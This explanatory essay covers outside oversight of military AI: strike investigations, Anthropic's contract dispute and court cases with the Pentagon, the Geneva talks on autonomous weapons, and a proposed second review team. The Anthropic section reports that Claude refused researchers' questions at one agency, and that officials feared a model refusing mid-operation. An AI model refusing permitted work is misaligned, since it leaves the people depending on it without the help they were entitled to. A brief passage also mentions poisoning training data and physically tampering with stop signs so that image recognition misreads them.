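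To judge an expert team's work, investigators would need the earlier drafts and any objections as well as the signed directive, because the final document may not show disagreements. They would need the source and date of each important fact, and the scenarios that the simulation expert ran. They would also need the exact version of the software and the sensor data it received, to rerun the software and see whether it made the same choice.

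Even then they might not learn why it made that choice. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the September hearing that small changes in input can greatly change the output of statistical AI, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A loitering munition poses a simpler problem, because it destroys its own records when it hits the target. A force could require it to transmit them first, but that is impossible if an enemy is jamming the link.

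Secrecy is the larger obstacle because governments classify targeting data and companies protect their software, so an investigator may be unable to see either. Marijan accepts that sensitive operational information will always need protection, but thinks states could be more open about how they test and monitor their systems. Investigators with security clearances could review what remains secret in private.

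Journalists investigate strikes without such access, but slowly and one case at a time. Marijan describes how The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. After the attack on Minab, Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Anyone could have found this online before the attack, but nobody outside the armed forces and their partners knew that the school's location was on a target list.

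### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier knows its software better than other outsiders do, and it can act early by limiting what a contract allows. The American company Anthropic tried to set such limits for Claude, its family of AI models. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the Pentagon and other national-security agencies had used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

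In contract talks that became public in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, with limits set by law rather than by a supplier. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It said that today's models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that using them would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he formally barred its products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, with opposite results.

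| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A section of the code that governs the armed forces | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Outcome | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion stands |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found "unlawful retaliation". The D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth had a reasonable basis for seeing a risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials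 feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals.

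The two sides also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions, which are much narrower. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that developers can't keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded.

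Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have decided yet.

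An expert team should share the Pentagon's worry about refusals, because soldiers may be in danger if software they depend on stops cooperating halfway through a mission. But a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract gives planners time to choose something else. The Pentagon had other choices, since by May it had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies on its classified systems. So even if Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of a weapon, the Pentagon could still use the weapon with another company's AI. A supplier also wouldn't normally see a directive, so it couldn't tell whether a team had set the limits badly.

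### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a non-binding text that could serve as a framework for rules, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference, held every five years, followed in November.

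The conference agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

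The convention works by consensus, so a few states can hold back the rest. *Banner Brief* reports that the conference's president proposed negotiating a binding protocol within two years, while the United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but it now won't come before 2028 and may not come at all.

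The UN held separate informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch asked states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they had put safeguards in place. It also asked them to develop shared good practice for testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after attacks. The briefing left autonomous weapons to the other talks, but its proposals would cover much of the software that an expert team might use to plan a mission.

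A treaty could ban some weapons worldwide before anyone builds them, which no other outside check could do. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on ships or missiles. An inspector can count drones, but software determines whether a drone waits for an operator or chooses its own targets, and the owner could change that software after the inspector leaves. States are also unlikely to show one another their mission plans. In practice a treaty would have to rely on each state to check its own teams, though it could require those checks.

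### Speed, secrecy and rivals

Critics of outside checks argue that war moves too fast for them. Human Rights Watch replies that a force can't choose a method that leaves no time for precautions and then use the lack of time as an excuse. In any case, legislators and certifiers do their work long before a mission. Their checks can still delay a weapon's arrival, and soldiers under drone attack may die while they wait for a better defence. ARI's exemption for defensive systems covers only its five-second rule, so a certification law would need its own fast route for these systems.

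Some outsiders could check the team even if its work is secret. ARI modelled its notification rule on existing ones for cyber operations and covert action, under which the government informs certain members of Congress about activities it keeps from the public. The public then has to trust those few people to object. Publishing how many directives outsiders reviewed and how many they sent back would give everyone else some evidence of whether they objected.

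The hardest objection is that an enemy may not accept such checks, and so could deploy weapons sooner and use them more freely. ARI answers that unchecked faults also help the enemy. Researchers have made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking tape on the sign, and an enemy could tamper with training data so that software learns to confuse civilian and military vehicles. A reviewer who finds such a weakness before launch protects the mission as well as civilians. But this answers the objection only for checks that find faults. If a rule forbids a weapon that works, the force gives up an advantage, and supporters of the rule have to argue that the civilian lives it saves are worth the loss.

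### A second team

Nobody on this list would normally read a directive before the commander signs it, but a second team could. It would have the same mix of professions as the first but different members, chosen by someone other than the commander. They could come from another service, an allied country or a civilian agency, with the security clearances to see everything.

No armed force appears to have tried this with an advance control directive, and no one appears to have published a proposal for it. Related fields do have precedents. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which design American nuclear weapons, review each other's work. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, later called Team B, reassess its intelligence on Soviet forces. The organisers picked people who already thought the CIA was underestimating the threat, and the group's conclusions proved exaggerated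 in several respects. A second team chosen because its members distrust autonomous weapons, or because they favour them, could be equally unhelpful.

The second team would be most useful if it worked out its own list of dangers before it read the first team's. The two lists would then give a rough estimate of how many dangers both teams had missed. Suppose the first team lists 12 ways in which the underwater patrol could go wrong, and the second lists 10, of which six are also on the first list. The first team found six of the second team's 10, or 60 percent. If it found 60 percent of all the dangers, the total is

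12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams have found 16 different dangers, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults inspectors missed. The estimate depends on the teams having worked independently and on every danger being equally easy to find. Obvious dangers are more likely to appear on both lists, so more than four are probably still missing.

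The teams could also set their main limits separately. If the first chose 21 days and the second chose five, the commander would learn that the figure depended heavily on who had chosen it. The teams might trace the difference to a factual question, such as how likely an evacuation was, and settle it with better intelligence. If they disagreed about how many civilian deaths would be excessive, more study wouldn't settle it, and a higher commander or the government would have to decide.

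A second team would roughly double the number of specialists needed for each directive, and lawyers and simulation experts are already scarce. A force could use a second team only for long missions out of contact and for standard directives that commanders intend to reuse. It would also have to keep the two teams from growing too used to each other. Occasionally, someone outside both teams could plant a fault in a draft, record whether the second team found it, and remove it before the commander signed.
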